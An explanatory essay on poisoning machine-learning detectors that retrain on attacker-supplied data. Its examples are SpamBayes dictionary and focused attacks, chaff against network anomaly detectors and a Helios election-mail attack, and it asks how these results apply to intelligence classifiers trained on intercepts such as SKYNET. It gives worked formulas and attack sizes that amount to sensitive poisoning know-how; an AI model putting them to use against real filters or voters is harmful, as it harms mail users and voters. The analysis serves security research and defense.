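# What poisoned spam filters and intrusion detectors teach about intelligence classifiers retrained on intercepted traffic

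## How a detector that keeps retraining learns from its opponent

Poisoning means corrupting a machine-learning model by influencing the data its owners train or retrain it on. Security researchers began trying it out in about 2006, and spam filters and network intrusion detectors were among the first systems they tested. Both learn from material that their opponents partly write. A spam filter learns what spam looks like from examples that include spammers' messages, and an intrusion detector learns what normal traffic looks like from links that intruders also use. An intelligence agency that retrains a classifier on intercepted communications is in a similar position, since the people it watches write some of what it collects. How far the civilian results apply to the agency depends on their assumptions, many of which concern the routine for collecting a detector's training data.

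### What the detectors do and how they fail

A spam filter sorts incoming email into spam and ham, the field's word for legitimate mail. In *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter* (2008), Nelson, Barreno and colleagues examined SpamBayes, a free filter with more than 700,000 downloads at the time. SpamBayes splits each message into tokens, which are words or other strings, and scores each token by how often it occurred in past spam and past ham. To classify a new message, it combines the scores of the most telling tokens and labels the message spam, ham or unsure. The scores come from a training set of already labeled messages rather than from hand-written rules.

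Network detectors use one of two strategies, called policy detection and anomaly detection in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 1999). In policy detection, the designers decide in advance which behavior is undesirable. An anomaly detector treats whatever is unusual for a given user or computer as suspect, so it needs a learned baseline of normal activity. Some network detectors learn from examples marked "normal" and "intrusion", much as a spam filter does. Others learn without labels. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Huang, Joseph and colleagues, 2011) describes one that monitors the volume of traffic on each of 54 links in a backbone network and learns the usual pattern from whatever the network carried.

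Both kinds of system produce false positives, which are harmless items they flag, and false negatives, which are harmful items they let through. In email, a false positive may mean that the recipient never reads a legitimate message. Nelson and colleagues add that putting ham (legitimate email) in the "unsure" folder is nearly as bad, because the user has to go through that folder by hand.

The damage that a given error rate does depends on how rare the harmful items are. Axelsson works this out for a small office network that produces a million log records a day. Two intrusions a day, each touching ten records, make 20 intrusive records in the million. Suppose the detector catches all 20 and also raises a false alarm on one harmless record in 100,000. That gives about ten false alarms, so two thirds of the alarms are real. If it instead raises a false alarm on one harmless record in 1,000,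 there are about a thousand false alarms and only 2 percent of alarms are real. Axelsson expected people to ignore the alarms at that point. The traffic figures are assumptions, but the arithmetic holds for any search for rare events, and it favors the attacker. An attacker can make the better detector useless by raising its false alarm rate by about a tenth of a percentage point, even though it would still classify 99.9 percent of records correctly. Spam filters can remain useful at higher false alarm rates because spam is common. It made up 57 percent of the messages in the collection that Nelson and colleagues used.

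### Why detectors need retraining

A detector that is never retrained goes out of date, a problem engineers call concept drift. Fernando and Komninos (2026), in *Evaluating and Combatting the Impact of Concept Drift*, trained a random forest (a classifier that pools the votes of many decision trees) to recognize the web addresses used in phishing messages. When trained and tested on addresses from 2016, it detected 86.3 percent of the phishing. On addresses from 2024, the same model detected only 56.9 percent, and its false positive rate rose from 10.8 to 19.3 percent. Training on 2021 data raised detection of the 2024 phishing addresses to 68.9 percent. The data came from several repositories, so differences in collection may account for part of the gap.

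Network traffic can change within weeks. Zha, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *Navigating the Latent Manifold*, compared two months of traffic at a large company and found that 1,357 of 42,875 sampled flows, about 3 percent, had drifted from the earlier pattern. In their main test at the company, a model trained on older traffic caught 94.96 percent of the attacks in that traffic but only 89.06 percent of those in newer traffic. Their updated model caught 98.14 percent. Zha and colleagues describe false alarms as a common effect of drift, but in this test the old model raised fewer of them on the newer traffic.

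The opponent causes some of the change. According to earlier research described in *Trident* (2026), a paper on malware detection, malware developers often submit early versions of their programs to public scanning services and rework the code until no scanner flags it. Zha and colleagues exclude drift caused by an adversary from their threat model. This matters because their system starts an update when it measures a change in the traffic, and the measurement does not identify who caused the change.

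### One turn of the cycle

A company might retrain its spam filter every week, the kind of schedule that Nelson and colleagues assume. During the week, the current model sorts incoming mail, and a person or the filter itself labels each message. At the end of the week, the operators add the labelled messages to the training set, perhaps discard the oldest ones, and run the learning algorithm again. The new model sorts the next week's mail, which then becomes training data too. The training window is the past data still in use at a given retraining.

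An outside attacker's data enters at the first step, when the mail arrives. The attacker needs only an address that accepts messages from strangers, not a password or access to the company's computers. The fraction of the training data that the attacker wrote is called the attacker's share, usually written ν (nu). If 101 of the attacker's messages join 10,000 others, ν is about 1 percent.

The source of labels varies by system. In malware detection, *Trident* describes experts periodically labeling new samples, often ones that differ from the existing data, and operators retraining on the enlarged set. Where labels are scarce, some intrusion detectors train on "pseudo-labels" that a model generates for new data. *Data-driven mitigation of catastrophic forgetting in dynamic physical layer attack detection* (2026) lists this as one of several updating methods. An anomaly detector that uses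 no labels treats everything in its training window as normal unless someone removes it.

The learning algorithm then searches for the model that makes the fewest or cheapest errors on the training set. Barreno, Nelson and colleagues (2010), in *The security of machine learning*, write the usual procedure as choosing the model f that minimizes

Σ ℓ(y, f(x)) + λρ(f),

where the sum runs over all training items x with their labels y, ℓ is the penalty for a wrong prediction, and λρ(f) is an extra charge for complicated models. Few errors on past data promise few errors on future data only if both come from the same distribution, which statisticians call the stationarity assumption. An attacker who writes some of the training items breaks it. Those items are terms in the sum like any others, and the algorithm will accept errors elsewhere in order to fit them.

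Each model also affects which data its successor is trained on. In the experiments that Huang and colleagues describe, the operators of the backbone detector delete whatever the current model flagged as anomalous and train the next model on the rest, so malicious traffic that goes unflagged one week is treated as normal in the next week's training. Spam filters have a similar loop, which depends on users' corrections. People notice spam in the inbox and correct the filter, but they are less likely to notice a legitimate message in the spam folder, so a filter that starts blocking legitimate mail gets little correction.

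All of this requires only the ability to add items to the training set. A person can do that by sending email, but changing, deleting or relabeling stored messages takes access that an outsider normally lacks. Huang and colleagues make a related distinction between an insertion model, in which the attacker adds a small number of items with any content, and an alteration model, in which the attacker can change every item, but only slightly.

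The choice of model depends on what the system counts as one item. For SpamBayes, an item is a message, and a spammer inserts messages. For the backbone detector, an item is the volume on every link during one interval, summed over all users of the network. An outsider can send extra packets but cannot delay other people's traffic or falsify the volume reports. Because those packets change a shared measurement, adding traffic lets the attacker alter data to a limited extent. The attacker's share ν is awkward to use in this case, so Huang and colleagues measure the added volume instead.

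### The contamination assumption

An outsider can poison a detector only if some of what they send enters its training data. Nelson and colleagues called this premise the contamination assumption and defended it by considering how victims might retrain. A victim who retrains on all mail will include whatever the attacker sends. If people label the training set by hand, they will correctly label the attack messages as spam and include them. If the victim retrains only on the filter's mistakes, the attacker may be able to write messages that the current filter misclassifies and that also do the intended damage.

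Nelson and colleagues' argument that an attacker can contaminate the training data is strongest for filters that retrain on all mail, where contamination is guaranteed. It is weaker for hand-labelled training sets, which are contaminated only if the people who assemble them include the attacker's messages. It is weakest for filters that retrain on their mistakes, because the attacker must predict how the current filter will err, and Nelson and colleagues say only that this may be possible. They give no figures on how many organizations retrain in each way, and they exclude the case of a user who inspects the training data and removes suspicious messages. In 2010, Barreno and colleagues wrote that the main obstacle to poisoning a filter so that it blocks legitimate mail is getting messages into the training set. They thought attackers could realistically do this in many cases, because many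 filters train on all available messages.

Nelson and colleagues also restricted the attacker in two ways. The attacker can choose the body of a message but not the headers, the lines of routing and sender information at the top, and every attack message enters training labeled as spam. Both restrictions make the attacker weaker than a real one might be. The researchers note that attack messages labeled as ham, or legitimate mail, could enable more powerful attacks that put spam in the inbox.

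The assumption is more plausible for the backbone detector, which trains on measurements of all traffic without anyone choosing examples. Those measurements already include the traffic of any attacker who can send data over the network. The remaining obstacle is that flagged anomalies are deleted before each retraining, but the attacker can try to keep their traffic below the level that gets flagged.

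### Three axes of attack

Barreno, Nelson and colleagues (2006), in *Can Machine Learning Be Secure?*, proposed a taxonomy that much later work uses, and the 2010 paper developed it. It sorts attacks on learning systems along three axes:

- **Influence.** A causative attack changes the training data and through it the model, which is to say that it is poisoning. An exploratory attack leaves training alone and exploits errors that the model already makes.
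- **Security violation.** An integrity attack produces false negatives, so that harmful items get through. An availability attack produces false positives, so that the detector blocks harmless items or becomes useless.
- **Specificity.** A targeted attack concerns one item or a narrow class of items, and an indiscriminate attack a broad class. Barreno and colleagues treat this axis as a spectrum.

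The axes are independent, which gives eight classes of attack.

The 2010 paper describes a hypothetical integrity attack on a spam filter. A spammer who plans to send the pitch "What watch do you want? Really, buy it now!" first sends a harmless message, "Watch what you buy now! Do you really want it?" A filter that considers only which words occur cannot tell the two apart. If the harmless message enters the training set as ham, the pitch is more likely to pass. But the filter has to retrain before the campaign begins, and words strongly associated with spam, such as "Viagra", are harder to make look harmless. The attack also requires the first message to be labeled ham, which Nelson and colleagues assume their attacker cannot achieve.

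The corresponding network example in the 2006 paper is an intrusion detector that learns not to flag a known exploit, a ready-made method of breaking into a system. The attack is targeted if the intruder needs one particular exploit to pass and indiscriminate if any will do. Huang and colleagues attacked the backbone detector with chaff, extra traffic sent only to distort the baseline, so that it would miss a later flood of traffic.

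In an availability attack on email, a contractor who wants to keep rivals' bids from a customer might send the customer spam full of the rivals' names and products. The filter then learns to treat those words as signs of spam. On a network, an attacker might make the detector reject so many legitimate web connections that the administrator switches it off.

The error an attack causes may not be the attacker's final goal. A spammer may poison a filter into blocking good mail so that the user disables it and reads the advertisements. Likewise, an administrator who turns off an intrusion detector because of false alarms lets in every intrusion it would have caught. Even a defender who worries only about harmful items getting through therefore has to consider availability attacks.

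The 2006 version of the scheme counted any flood of errors that disabled the system, including false negatives, as an availability attack, but the 2010 version ties availability mainly to false positives. Huang and colleagues added a third violation, privacy, for attacks that extract confidential information from a model. The current taxonomy from NIST (2025), the US standards agency, keeps availability, integrity and privacy as attackers' goals, and for predictive models it covers evasion, poisoning and privacy attacks, according to an OECD summary.

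### Poisoning and evasion

An exploratory integrity attack, usually called evasion, changes the harmful item and leaves the model as it is. Spammers add words that the filter associates with legitimate mail, replace telltale words with synonyms, or misspell them. Intruders rewrite an exploit so that it achieves the same result through a sequence of operations that resembles normal use.

Barreno and colleagues describe exploratory and causative attacks as two versions of a game. In both, the defender chooses a learning algorithm H, and training on a dataset X yields the model f = H(X). In the exploratory version, the attacker does not influence X and only chooses items for f to classify. In the causative version, the attacker also influences X, and therefore f. Evasion must succeed with each harmful item, although the same trick may work many times. A poisoned model keeps making errors, including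 on other people's messages, until a later retraining corrects it. Poisoning is also slower, since it has no effect until the next retraining.

Huang and colleagues reported in 2011 that spammers' known attacks on working filters tended to be evasion rather than poisoning, and they studied poisoning of SpamBayes through their own experiments. In *Empirical Analysis of Evasion and Poisoning Against Malware Data Drift Detection*, Yang, Lie and Papernot (2026) tested both kinds of attack against malware classifiers together with the tools that detect drift. They found that attacks built for the classifiers work differently against the drift detectors.

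When a detector keeps retraining, an attack that evades it can also poison it. An intruder's traffic that an anomaly detector misses this week stays in the data and helps define normal traffic for the next model. Huang and colleagues describe retraining both as a defense, because it counters opponents who have learned how a detector behaves, and as a way for an attacker to amplify a weak attack over many rounds.

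## What is different about training on intercepted traffic

Intelligence agencies have the same reason to retrain as mail providers do. In September 2011 GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, wrote that communications change over time and that "any algorithm must be periodically retrained", in a book of research problems for the Heilbronn Institute for Mathematical Research. The book later leaked in a file that opens with, and is named after, GCHQ's risk checklist *What's the worst that could happen?* (2016). Very little else is public about how agencies retrain, so outsiders have to infer the rest from descriptions of particular classifiers.

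### The public record

A triage classifier determines which intercepted items an analyst sees first, or at all. By 2011 GCHQ had built several experimental classifiers but put few into operation because, according to the book, it was short of reliably labeled examples. One experiment sorted web pages by topic to find those with information on chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, using 6,705 pages labeled by an analyst. Another sorted text by genre. None of the labeled datasets listed in the book is for recognizing a language or a speaker.

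Several of the other classifiers used only metadata, roughly the record of who contacted whom and when. GCHQ collected metadata from every communication on the links it monitored, but it generally processed content, meaning what people said or wrote, only when it had a reason to target one of the parties. Its spam classifier therefore had to work without the content of emails. It sorted email addresses by the kind of messages they sent, and its training set held 1,809 addresses in 11 classes. A payphone detector had a list of 97,993 known payphones, nearly all of them in Spain, and no labels for any other number.

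The book also describes searching metadata for unusual patterns. People who buy phones and use them only to call each other may think this is safe, but they stand out because almost everyone else's phone connects to one giant network of calls. The book suggests looking for anomalies in bulk traffic to detect hackers, and adds that GCHQ was doing very little of this on its live data.

The NSA, the US signals intelligence agency, used the best-known intelligence classifier, SKYNET, to look for couriers working for al-Qaeda's leaders. The Intercept's *SKYNET* (2015) reproduces the agency's slides, dated June 2012. The analysts searched the metadata of about 55 million phone identifiers in Pakistan, using 80 features that included travel patterns. They knew of only seven courier phones. To test the method, they held back each of the seven in turn, trained a random forest to tell the other six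 from randomly drawn phones, and checked whether it could find the one they had held back. They assumed that the randomly drawn phones were all harmless.

When the analysts allowed the forest to miss half of the couriers, it raised false alarms on 0.18 percent of the other phones. After they added positive examples by searching the agency's reports for the word "courier" and keeping the mobile numbers with interesting travel patterns, the false alarm rate fell to 0.008 percent. Across 55 million phones, the first rate means about 99,000 false alarms, as Nextgov's *Did NSA's Terrorist-Hunting SKYNET Computer Target Innocents?* (2016) points out. The second means about 4,400. Analysts would not have needed to read either list in full, because the model also ranked the phones. Of the 500 with the highest scores, 21 were already under surveillance, which the analysts took as a good sign. Another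 high-scoring phone probably belonged to a man whom the slides list as an Al Jazeera employee.

These error rates are weak evidence of how well SKYNET worked. With seven known couriers, a 50 percent miss rate means only three or four missed phones. Privacy International's *NSA SKYNET may have killed thousands of innocent people* reports that the data scientist Patrick Ball called the NSA's methods "ridiculously optimistic" because of a flaw in the training. According to Popular Science's *Can The NSA's Machines Recognize A Terrorist?*, the public does not know whether the agency refined SKYNET, dropped it or used it.

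In 2025, +972 Magazine's *Israel developing ChatGPT-like tool that weaponizes surveillance of Palestinians* described a language model that Unit 8200, an Israeli military intelligence unit, was training on millions of intercepted Arabic conversations. The Irish Examiner's *Israeli military creating ChatGPT-like tool using vast collection of Palestinian surveillance data* reported that a former military intelligence technologist who said he oversaw the project had revealed part of it in a public talk.

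None of these sources describes a retraining schedule or a rule for admitting new intercepts to a training set. The most detailed ones date from 2011 and 2012, and agencies may work differently now.

### What a target might want

For a triage classifier, a positive is an item worth an analyst's time. Poisoning the model so that it passes over a group's messages is an integrity attack, and poisoning it to swamp analysts with false leads is an availability attack. Either attack can be targeted or indiscriminate. A smuggling ring may only need its own shipping messages to go unread, whereas a hostile intelligence service may want to make the model useless on every subject. A targeted availability attack could send analysts after a rival, much as the contractor in the email example got a competitor's bids blocked.

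Analysts have little tolerance for false leads. GCHQ's book says that an analyst given three leads, one of them probably of interest, might have time to follow them up. A list of 300 with five of interest is "not much use".

Ordinary spam has already had this effect on intercept systems, apparently without anyone intending it. In 2010, the search terms that Germany's foreign intelligence service, the BND, used on international traffic matched about 37 million items, up from about 7 million the year before. The BND judged 213 of them relevant, or about one in 175,000. In the Deutscher Bundestag's *Bericht gemäß § 14 Absatz 1 Satz 2 des Gesetzes* (2012), the parliamentary panel that oversees the BND attributed the rise partly to spam. By general estimates, spam made up about 90 percent of international email, and it often contained the same topical words as the search terms. A lawyer who sued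 over the surveillance disputed this explanation and blamed greater technical capacity or vaguer search terms. In Omnilex's *Rechtsschutz gegen Anordnung einer strategischen Beschränkung des Telekommunikationsverkehrs durch den Bundesnachrichtendienst* (2014), the Federal Administrative Court dismissed the case as inadmissible without settling the point.

The NSA had a similar problem in September 2011. Someone hacked the Yahoo account of a person the agency was monitoring in connection with Iran's Quds Force and sent spam to all the account's contacts, some of which were groups with hundreds or thousands of members. According to the NSA's slides *Content Acquisition Optimization*, the system collected the spam and then collected recipients' inboxes whenever the recipients viewed them. The volume rose so sharply that the agency made an emergency decision to stop collecting on the account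 at two of its sites. The irrelevant material thus had the effect that an integrity attack aims for, because the agency lost part of its coverage of a target.

Both systems show that an agency can receive a great deal of unwanted material without an opponent having to break into anything. They selected traffic by fixed search terms or addresses, so neither is an example of a poisoned learned model.

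Users seldom notice when a spam filter blocks legitimate mail, so availability attacks on email tend to escape correction. Analysts see the false leads that a triage classifier sends them and can correct it, but they do not see the messages it passes over, so in intelligence integrity attacks tend to escape correction instead. An agency can reduce the problem by having people read a random sample of the rejected messages, though a small sample will rarely contain a rare kind of message.

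A mail provider and an intelligence service differ in five ways that affect how much an attacker can do by writing training data: how much of each class the attacker writes, where the labels come from, what the attacker can observe, whether there is a trusted reference set, and how long the training window is.

### The attacker's share of each class

A large mail provider has plenty of spam and legitimate mail, written by many people. One spammer usually accounts for a small part of the spam and hardly any of the legitimate mail. An intelligence service may have millions of harmless items and only a handful of the kind it is looking for, all from a few authors.

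Suppose an agency collects 50 million messages in a month and its analysts label 400 of them as concerning one arms-smuggling route. The smugglers wrote 300 of those 400, along with 200 messages that the agency treats as harmless. Their 500 messages make up only 0.001 percent of the collection, but they wrote 75 percent of the rare class, the messages labeled as concerning the route.

The figure changes again if the agency discards most of the harmless messages before training, as the SKYNET analysts did when they used a random sample of phones. If it keeps all 400 smuggling messages and a random 40,000 of the others, the smugglers' 200 harmless messages will almost certainly drop out, but their other 300 will remain. The attacker's share ν is now 300 out of 40,400, or about 0.7 percent, more than 700 times their share of the full collection. A result for a given ν is therefore of little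 use for intercepts unless we know which dataset ν refers to.

The 300 messages are genuine, and the agency needs them to learn what the smugglers' traffic looks like, so the smugglers are not poisoning the model merely by writing most of the examples in a class. But they can change what it learns by changing how they write, and the class has few other examples to outweigh theirs.

SKYNET had the same imbalance. One false courier added to the seven known ones would have made up an eighth of the positives, while a phone in the general population had about a one in 550 chance of appearing in a random sample of 100,000. The agency is therefore more vulnerable than a mail provider to poisoning of the rare class, but less vulnerable to poisoning of the harmless background, where one group's traffic is a tiny part of the whole.

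The group's messages also have to reach the training set. In 2011 GCHQ had about 200 internet links under sustained collection and access to many more, and it changed which ones it monitored to suit its operations. It discarded most of the traffic from those links. The contamination assumption is easiest to defend for metadata from a monitored link, which GCHQ collected without selection, and for the content of communications by people an agency already targets. A group the agency has not noticed may be unable to get its messages into a content classifier's training set.

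### Who supplies the labels

Mail providers get many of their labels from users who mark messages as spam. These labels are plentiful and arrive quickly, but spammers can attack them by opening accounts and marking messages themselves. In an intelligence agency, staff label the intercepts, so a target outside the agency cannot submit labels. The agency is therefore better protected against such attacks, as long as its staff read the items they label.

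But reading takes time, and the agency has far fewer labels. Some of GCHQ's classifiers ran on metadata that staff could label only by looking at the content. Because of policy and data volume, staff had content for only a small part of the metadata, and GCHQ warned that this part was not a random sample. A model trained on it can learn what is typical of the people the agency had already chosen to target.

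The shortage encourages agencies to label automatically, which gives the target some influence again. GCHQ labeled a set of 799,541 internet connections by matching known patterns in their content, much of which is determined by the people communicating. The SKYNET analysts drew phones at random and labeled them harmless for that reason alone. If the sample had included an undiscovered courier's phone, the algorithm would have been trained on it as an example of harmless behavior.

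GCHQ also proposed active learning, in which the algorithm selects items for a person to label next. The person still decides on the label, but the selection depends partly on the data, including whatever the target sent.

### What the attacker can observe

A spammer can open an account with a large mail provider, send it test messages and see which ones reach the inbox, then repeat the test after the next retraining to find out whether the poisoning worked. The intelligence service has its clearest advantage here, because a target of surveillance usually cannot tell whether an agency intercepted a message, let alone how a classifier scored it or whether it entered a training set.

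The secrecy is incomplete. A raid or an arrest may reveal that someone read a message, but not whether a classifier, an informant or a search term led to it. Leaks can reveal more, and the SKYNET slides showed the public what kind of behavior the model looked for. GCHQ asked its researchers to treat such patterns as particularly sensitive. A lack of reaction is harder for a target to interpret, because an agency may read a message and choose not to act.

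### Whether a trusted reference set exists

A trusted reference set is labeled data that the defender knows the attacker did not write or label. A mail provider can build one for legitimate mail from the messages of its own employees or of volunteers whose accounts it has checked. Spam is harder because spammers write the real examples, but the provider can collect it from many unrelated senders.

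An intelligence service has trouble getting trustworthy examples of either class. Its targets write the genuine examples of the rare class. An informant or a captured device may confirm that a message came from a smuggler, but not that the smuggler wrote it without trying to mislead. For the harmless class, the service needs ordinary traffic from the population it monitors, and it cannot easily verify that none of that traffic comes from a target. Its own employees' messages would be trustworthy, but they would be very different from the traffic it monitors, such as phone records from Pakistan.

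Agencies can make their own positive examples for some tasks. To train a detector for messages hidden in pictures, GCHQ took intercepted images and inserted hidden data into some of them. It knew which images it had altered, but acknowledged that some of the supposedly clean ones might already have contained hidden messages.

Official advice on training data assumes more control over the source than an agency has over intercepts. In May 2025 the NSA's Artificial Intelligence Security Center and other agencies issued joint guidance (NSA, 2025). Its intended readers include owners of national security systems (*New Best Practices Guide for Securing AI Data Released*, from the US cybersecurity agency CISA, 2025), and it covers poisoned data and data drift (*NSA Releases New Guidance for AI Data Security*, ADMIN Magazine). Its first step, as summarized in Cyber Exchange's *National Cyber Security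 Centre* (2025), is to use data only from authoritative sources as far as possible and to keep a cryptographically signed record of where the data came from.

An agency could sign each intercept when it records it, which would help show that nobody had altered the file afterwards. But the signature would not make the sender an authoritative source, and a poisoning message written before interception would pass the check. A mail provider has less of this problem, mainly because it can obtain trustworthy examples of legitimate mail.

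### How long the training window is

A short training window removes an attacker's data sooner but leaves less data from other people to dilute it, so the window's length affects how far an attacker can move a baseline. A mail provider can choose that length fairly freely because new spam and legitimate mail arrive every day.

An intelligence service has less freedom because the law may limit how long it can keep harmless traffic. The German rules discussed in the judgment in Omnilex require the BND to check intercepts and delete irrelevant ones, both without delay. A service under such rules would struggle to build a long record of normal communications. GCHQ gave its researchers large metadata sets that typically covered the last six months. The Business and Human Rights Resource Centre's *Microsoft Azure allegedly enables indiscriminate mass surveillance of the Palestinian population*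 describes an expansive archive of Palestinian communications that Unit 8200 stored on a cloud platform. Such an archive would allow a longer training window. Storage periods set only the maximum, however, and an agency may train on much less than it keeps.

Examples of the rare class, however, are too scarce to discard. An agency with seven known couriers has to keep the old examples at each retraining, so a misleading one could stay in use for years. GCHQ still offered researchers its labeled spam data in 2011, although its collection had changed considerably since it gathered the labels. A mail provider can drop a suspect month of data and soon replace it, but an agency that drops a month may lose most of its examples of the traffic it most wants to find.

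## Spam filters taught to block legitimate mail

Nelson and colleagues tried availability attacks on SpamBayes. The attacker sends spam full of ordinary words, and once the victim retrains the filter on it, the filter begins to treat those words as signs of spam and to block legitimate mail. SpamBayes is simple enough that a reader can trace the damage by hand, from the score of one word to the classification of a whole message.

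### How SpamBayes reaches a verdict

Filters of this kind became popular after August 2002, when the programmer Paul Graham, in *A Plan for Spam*, described one that estimated from past mail how strongly each word pointed to spam. Gary Robinson later revised the formulas, and SpamBayes uses Robinson's version. For each token w, it counts the training messages that contain w, ignoring repeats within a message, and computes a raw score:

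P(w) = N_H · N_S(w) / [N_H · N_S(w) + N_S · N_H(w)]

N_S and N_H are the numbers of spam and ham messages in the training set, and N_S(w) and N_H(w) are the numbers that contain w. The formula compares the fraction of spam that contains w with the fraction of ham that does. If a token occurs in 2 percent of spam and 1 percent of ham, its raw score is 2/(2 + 1), or about 0.67, however many messages of each kind there are. SpamBayes therefore scores tokens as if spam and ham were equally common.

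A word that has occurred once, in one spam message, would get a raw score of 1 on almost no evidence. SpamBayes therefore pulls each score toward a neutral value x:

f(w) = [s · x + N(w) · P(w)] / [s + N(w)]

N(w) is the number of training messages containing w, and s sets the strength of the pull. The defaults are x = 0.5 and s = 1, according to *Behavior of Machine Learning Algorithms in Adversarial Environments* (Nelson, 2010), a doctoral thesis that extends the 2008 work. The smoothing matters for a word seen in one or two messages but has little effect on a word seen in 50.

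To classify a new message, SpamBayes takes up to 150 of its tokens, choosing those with scores furthest from 0.5 and ignoring any between 0.4 and 0.6. It combines them by Fisher's method, a statistical procedure for pooling independent tests:

S = 1 − C(−2 Σ log f(w))

H = 1 − C(−2 Σ log(1 − f(w)))

I = (1 + S − H) / 2

The sums run over the n chosen tokens, and C is the cumulative chi-square distribution with 2n degrees of freedom. S is near 1 when the tokens point to spam, and H is near 1 when they point to ham. The final score I ranges from 0 to 1, and by default SpamBayes labels a message ham if I is at most 0.15, spam if I is above 0.9, and unsure otherwise.

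### What 100 attack emails do to one word

Suppose the training set holds 5,000 spam and 5,000 ham messages, and a word occurs in 50 of the ham and none of the spam. Its raw score is 0 and its smoothed score is 0.5/51, or about 0.01, so it is strong evidence of ham. The attacker then sends 100 emails containing the word, and the victim correctly labels them spam and retrains. Now 100 of 5,100 spam messages contain the word, against 50 of 5,000 ham. The raw score becomes 500,000/755,000, or about 0.66, and smoothing barely changes it, so the word is now mild evidence of spam.

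The same 100 emails affect rarer and more common words very differently. The last column below gives the score of a message whose only informative tokens are ten words of the kind listed in that row. Before the attack, such a message scores close to 0 in every row.

| Ham messages containing the word | Word's score before | Word's score after | Message score after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.08 | 0.95 | 1.00 (spam) |
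| 50 | 0.01 | 0.66 | 0.81 (unsure) |
| 1,000 | 0.00 | 0.09 | 0.00 (ham) |

The attack puts each word into about 2 percent of the spam, which is 20 times the rate in legitimate mail for the rarest word in the table and a tenth of the rate for the most common. But rare words are less likely to appear in the mail the attacker wants blocked, so Nelson describes the choice of words as a trade-off.

SpamBayes scores each word separately, so adding one word to an attack email does not weaken the effect of another. Raising a word's score also generally raises the score of any message that contains it. Exceptions occur, such as when a word's score moves into the ignored band between 0.4 and 0.6, but they made little difference in the experiments. An attacker who knows nothing about the victim's mail therefore does best to include as many words as possible, while one who knows what a particular message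 will say needs only the words in that message. Nelson and colleagues tested both cases.

### The dictionary attack

In a dictionary attack, each email contains a long list of words. One version used the 98,568 words of Aspell, a free English spelling dictionary. Another used the 90,000 most frequent words in a collection of posts from Usenet, a network of online discussion groups. The researchers also simulated an ideal attack in which each email contained every possible token, which no real email could do.

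The test mail came from the TREC 2005 corpus, a public collection built around Enron's email. The researchers drew 10,000 messages, half of them spam, and repeatedly trained the filter on nine tenths and tested it on the rest. With 101 attack emails, about 1 percent of the training set, the Usenet version made the filter misclassify 36 percent of legitimate messages. When Nelson reran the experiment for the thesis, the Usenet version caused 37 percent to be misclassified, the Aspell dictionary 18 percent, and the ideal attack 96 percent. A list of only 25,000 Usenet words did about as much harm as the whole Aspell dictionary, because it included the slang and misspellings found in real messages.

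These figures count ham labeled either spam or unsure. In a separate test on inboxes of about 1,000 messages, again with 1 percent contamination, the Usenet attack made the filter label 24 percent of ham as spam and 29 percent as unsure. Whether the recipient sees the unsure messages depends on how the mail program handles them.

The 1 percent figure also makes the attack look smaller than it was. Nelson and colleagues point out that when the attacker sent 2 percent of the messages, the Usenet emails held about 6.4 times as many tokens as the whole original dataset. The attacker's share ν was therefore 2 percent by messages but about 86 percent by tokens. A word's score in SpamBayes depends on how many of the messages containing that word came from the attacker, not on either of these overall shares. For the word in 50 ham messages, that was 100 out of 150.

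Because the attack emails are so long, one defense is to limit the number of tokens that the filter learns from any one email, as Justin Mason (2008) proposed in *interesting paper*, a message to the SpamBayes mailing list. Nelson found that fewer than 1 percent of the ham in the TREC corpus exceeded 5,000 tokens, although the collection lacked many of its original attachments. Nelson also warned that an attacker could split the list over more and shorter emails, but that would make the attack much easier to notice. Under a limit of 5,000 tokens, 101 copies of a 90,000-word list would take 1,818 emails, or about 15 percent of the enlarged training set. The limit would also make the number of attack emails a better measure of the attacker's influence. The researchers also tested two other defenses, screening training messages and adjusting the thresholds.

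### The focused attack

In a focused attack, the attacker fills spam with words likely to appear in one future message, as in the earlier example of the rival bids. Nelson and colleagues randomly chose 20 legitimate emails as targets and added 300 attack emails to a 5,000-message inbox, half of it spam. When the attacker guessed 30 percent of a target's tokens, the filter changed its classification of 60 percent of the targets. The paper describes 300 emails as 16 percent of the original training set, but 300 is 6 percent of 5,000, so the counts are a better guide than the percentage.

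In the 2008 experiment, the filter misclassified the target 32 percent of the time when the attacker sent 100 emails and guessed half the target's tokens. In a later experiment by Nelson with a 10,000-message inbox, the attacker sent 101 emails, again with half the tokens guessed, and the filter labeled the target spam or unsure more than 90 percent of the time. The later experiment used only targets with more than 100 tokens and gave the attacker exactly half of each target's tokens, whereas in 2008 the share varied by chance from message to message. Nelson considers the later figures more accurate.

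An attacker who can guess only a small share of the words in a legitimate message mostly makes the filter unsure about that message. In Nelson's test on inboxes of about 1,000 messages with 1 percent contamination, guessing 30 percent of the tokens moved 65 percent of the target messages to unsure and only 5 percent to spam. Guessing 90 percent moved 79 percent of them to spam. The attack therefore works best against messages with predictable wording.

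In *Reverse Bayesian poisoning*, Jonker, Mauw and Schmitz studied whether an attacker could keep people from voting by making their spam filters block messages from Helios, an online voting system. Helios emails each voter a password needed to vote, and its messages follow a published template. They trained Bogofilter, which uses the same learning algorithm as SpamBayes, on mail from the Enron collection, then added up to 50 attack emails that alternated words from the Helios template with words typical of spam. In some cases, fewer than 50 were enough to push genuine election messages above Bogofilter's 99 percent threshold for spam.

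Each attack email had 115 words, about the length of a real Helios message, so a size limit would not have stopped it. In the main results, the filter had already learned from 11,000 messages, so the attacker supplied less than half a percent of its training mail. The test was limited to a single filter and simulated elections, and it assumed that the victim would mark every attack email as spam. Bogofilter can also retrain on its own classifications, and with that setting on, the attack needs no action by the victim. Jonker and colleagues did not try the attack on Gmail for fear of blocking messages from real elections. They suggest that voters add the election address to a list of approved senders, and that officials announce through another channel that the passwords have been sent.

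### The dispute over Bayesian poisoning

For several years before these experiments, people who built spam filters disagreed about whether "Bayesian poisoning" was possible. The term refers to Bayes' theorem, which the filters used, and people applied the term to evasion as well as to poisoning in the strict sense.

In *Will Filters Kill Spam?*, Graham (2002) doubted that spammers could outweigh the incriminating words in an advertisement. They would need words that are especially common in one recipient's legitimate mail, such as friends' names or terms used at work, and Graham thought they had no way to find these out. Eight months later, in *So Far, So Good*, Graham (2003) reported that spammers' tricks were not working and that the filter still caught more than 99.7 percent of spam. In reply to a related argument, the programmer Skip Montanaro said that a spammer could collect such words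 from a person's web pages and public posts (quoted in Graham-Cumming, 2004, *spam classification breaker*).

Graham's argument was about getting spam into the inbox. It does not apply to an attacker who wants to block legitimate mail, because that attacker can send a whole dictionary without knowing which words are special to the recipient.

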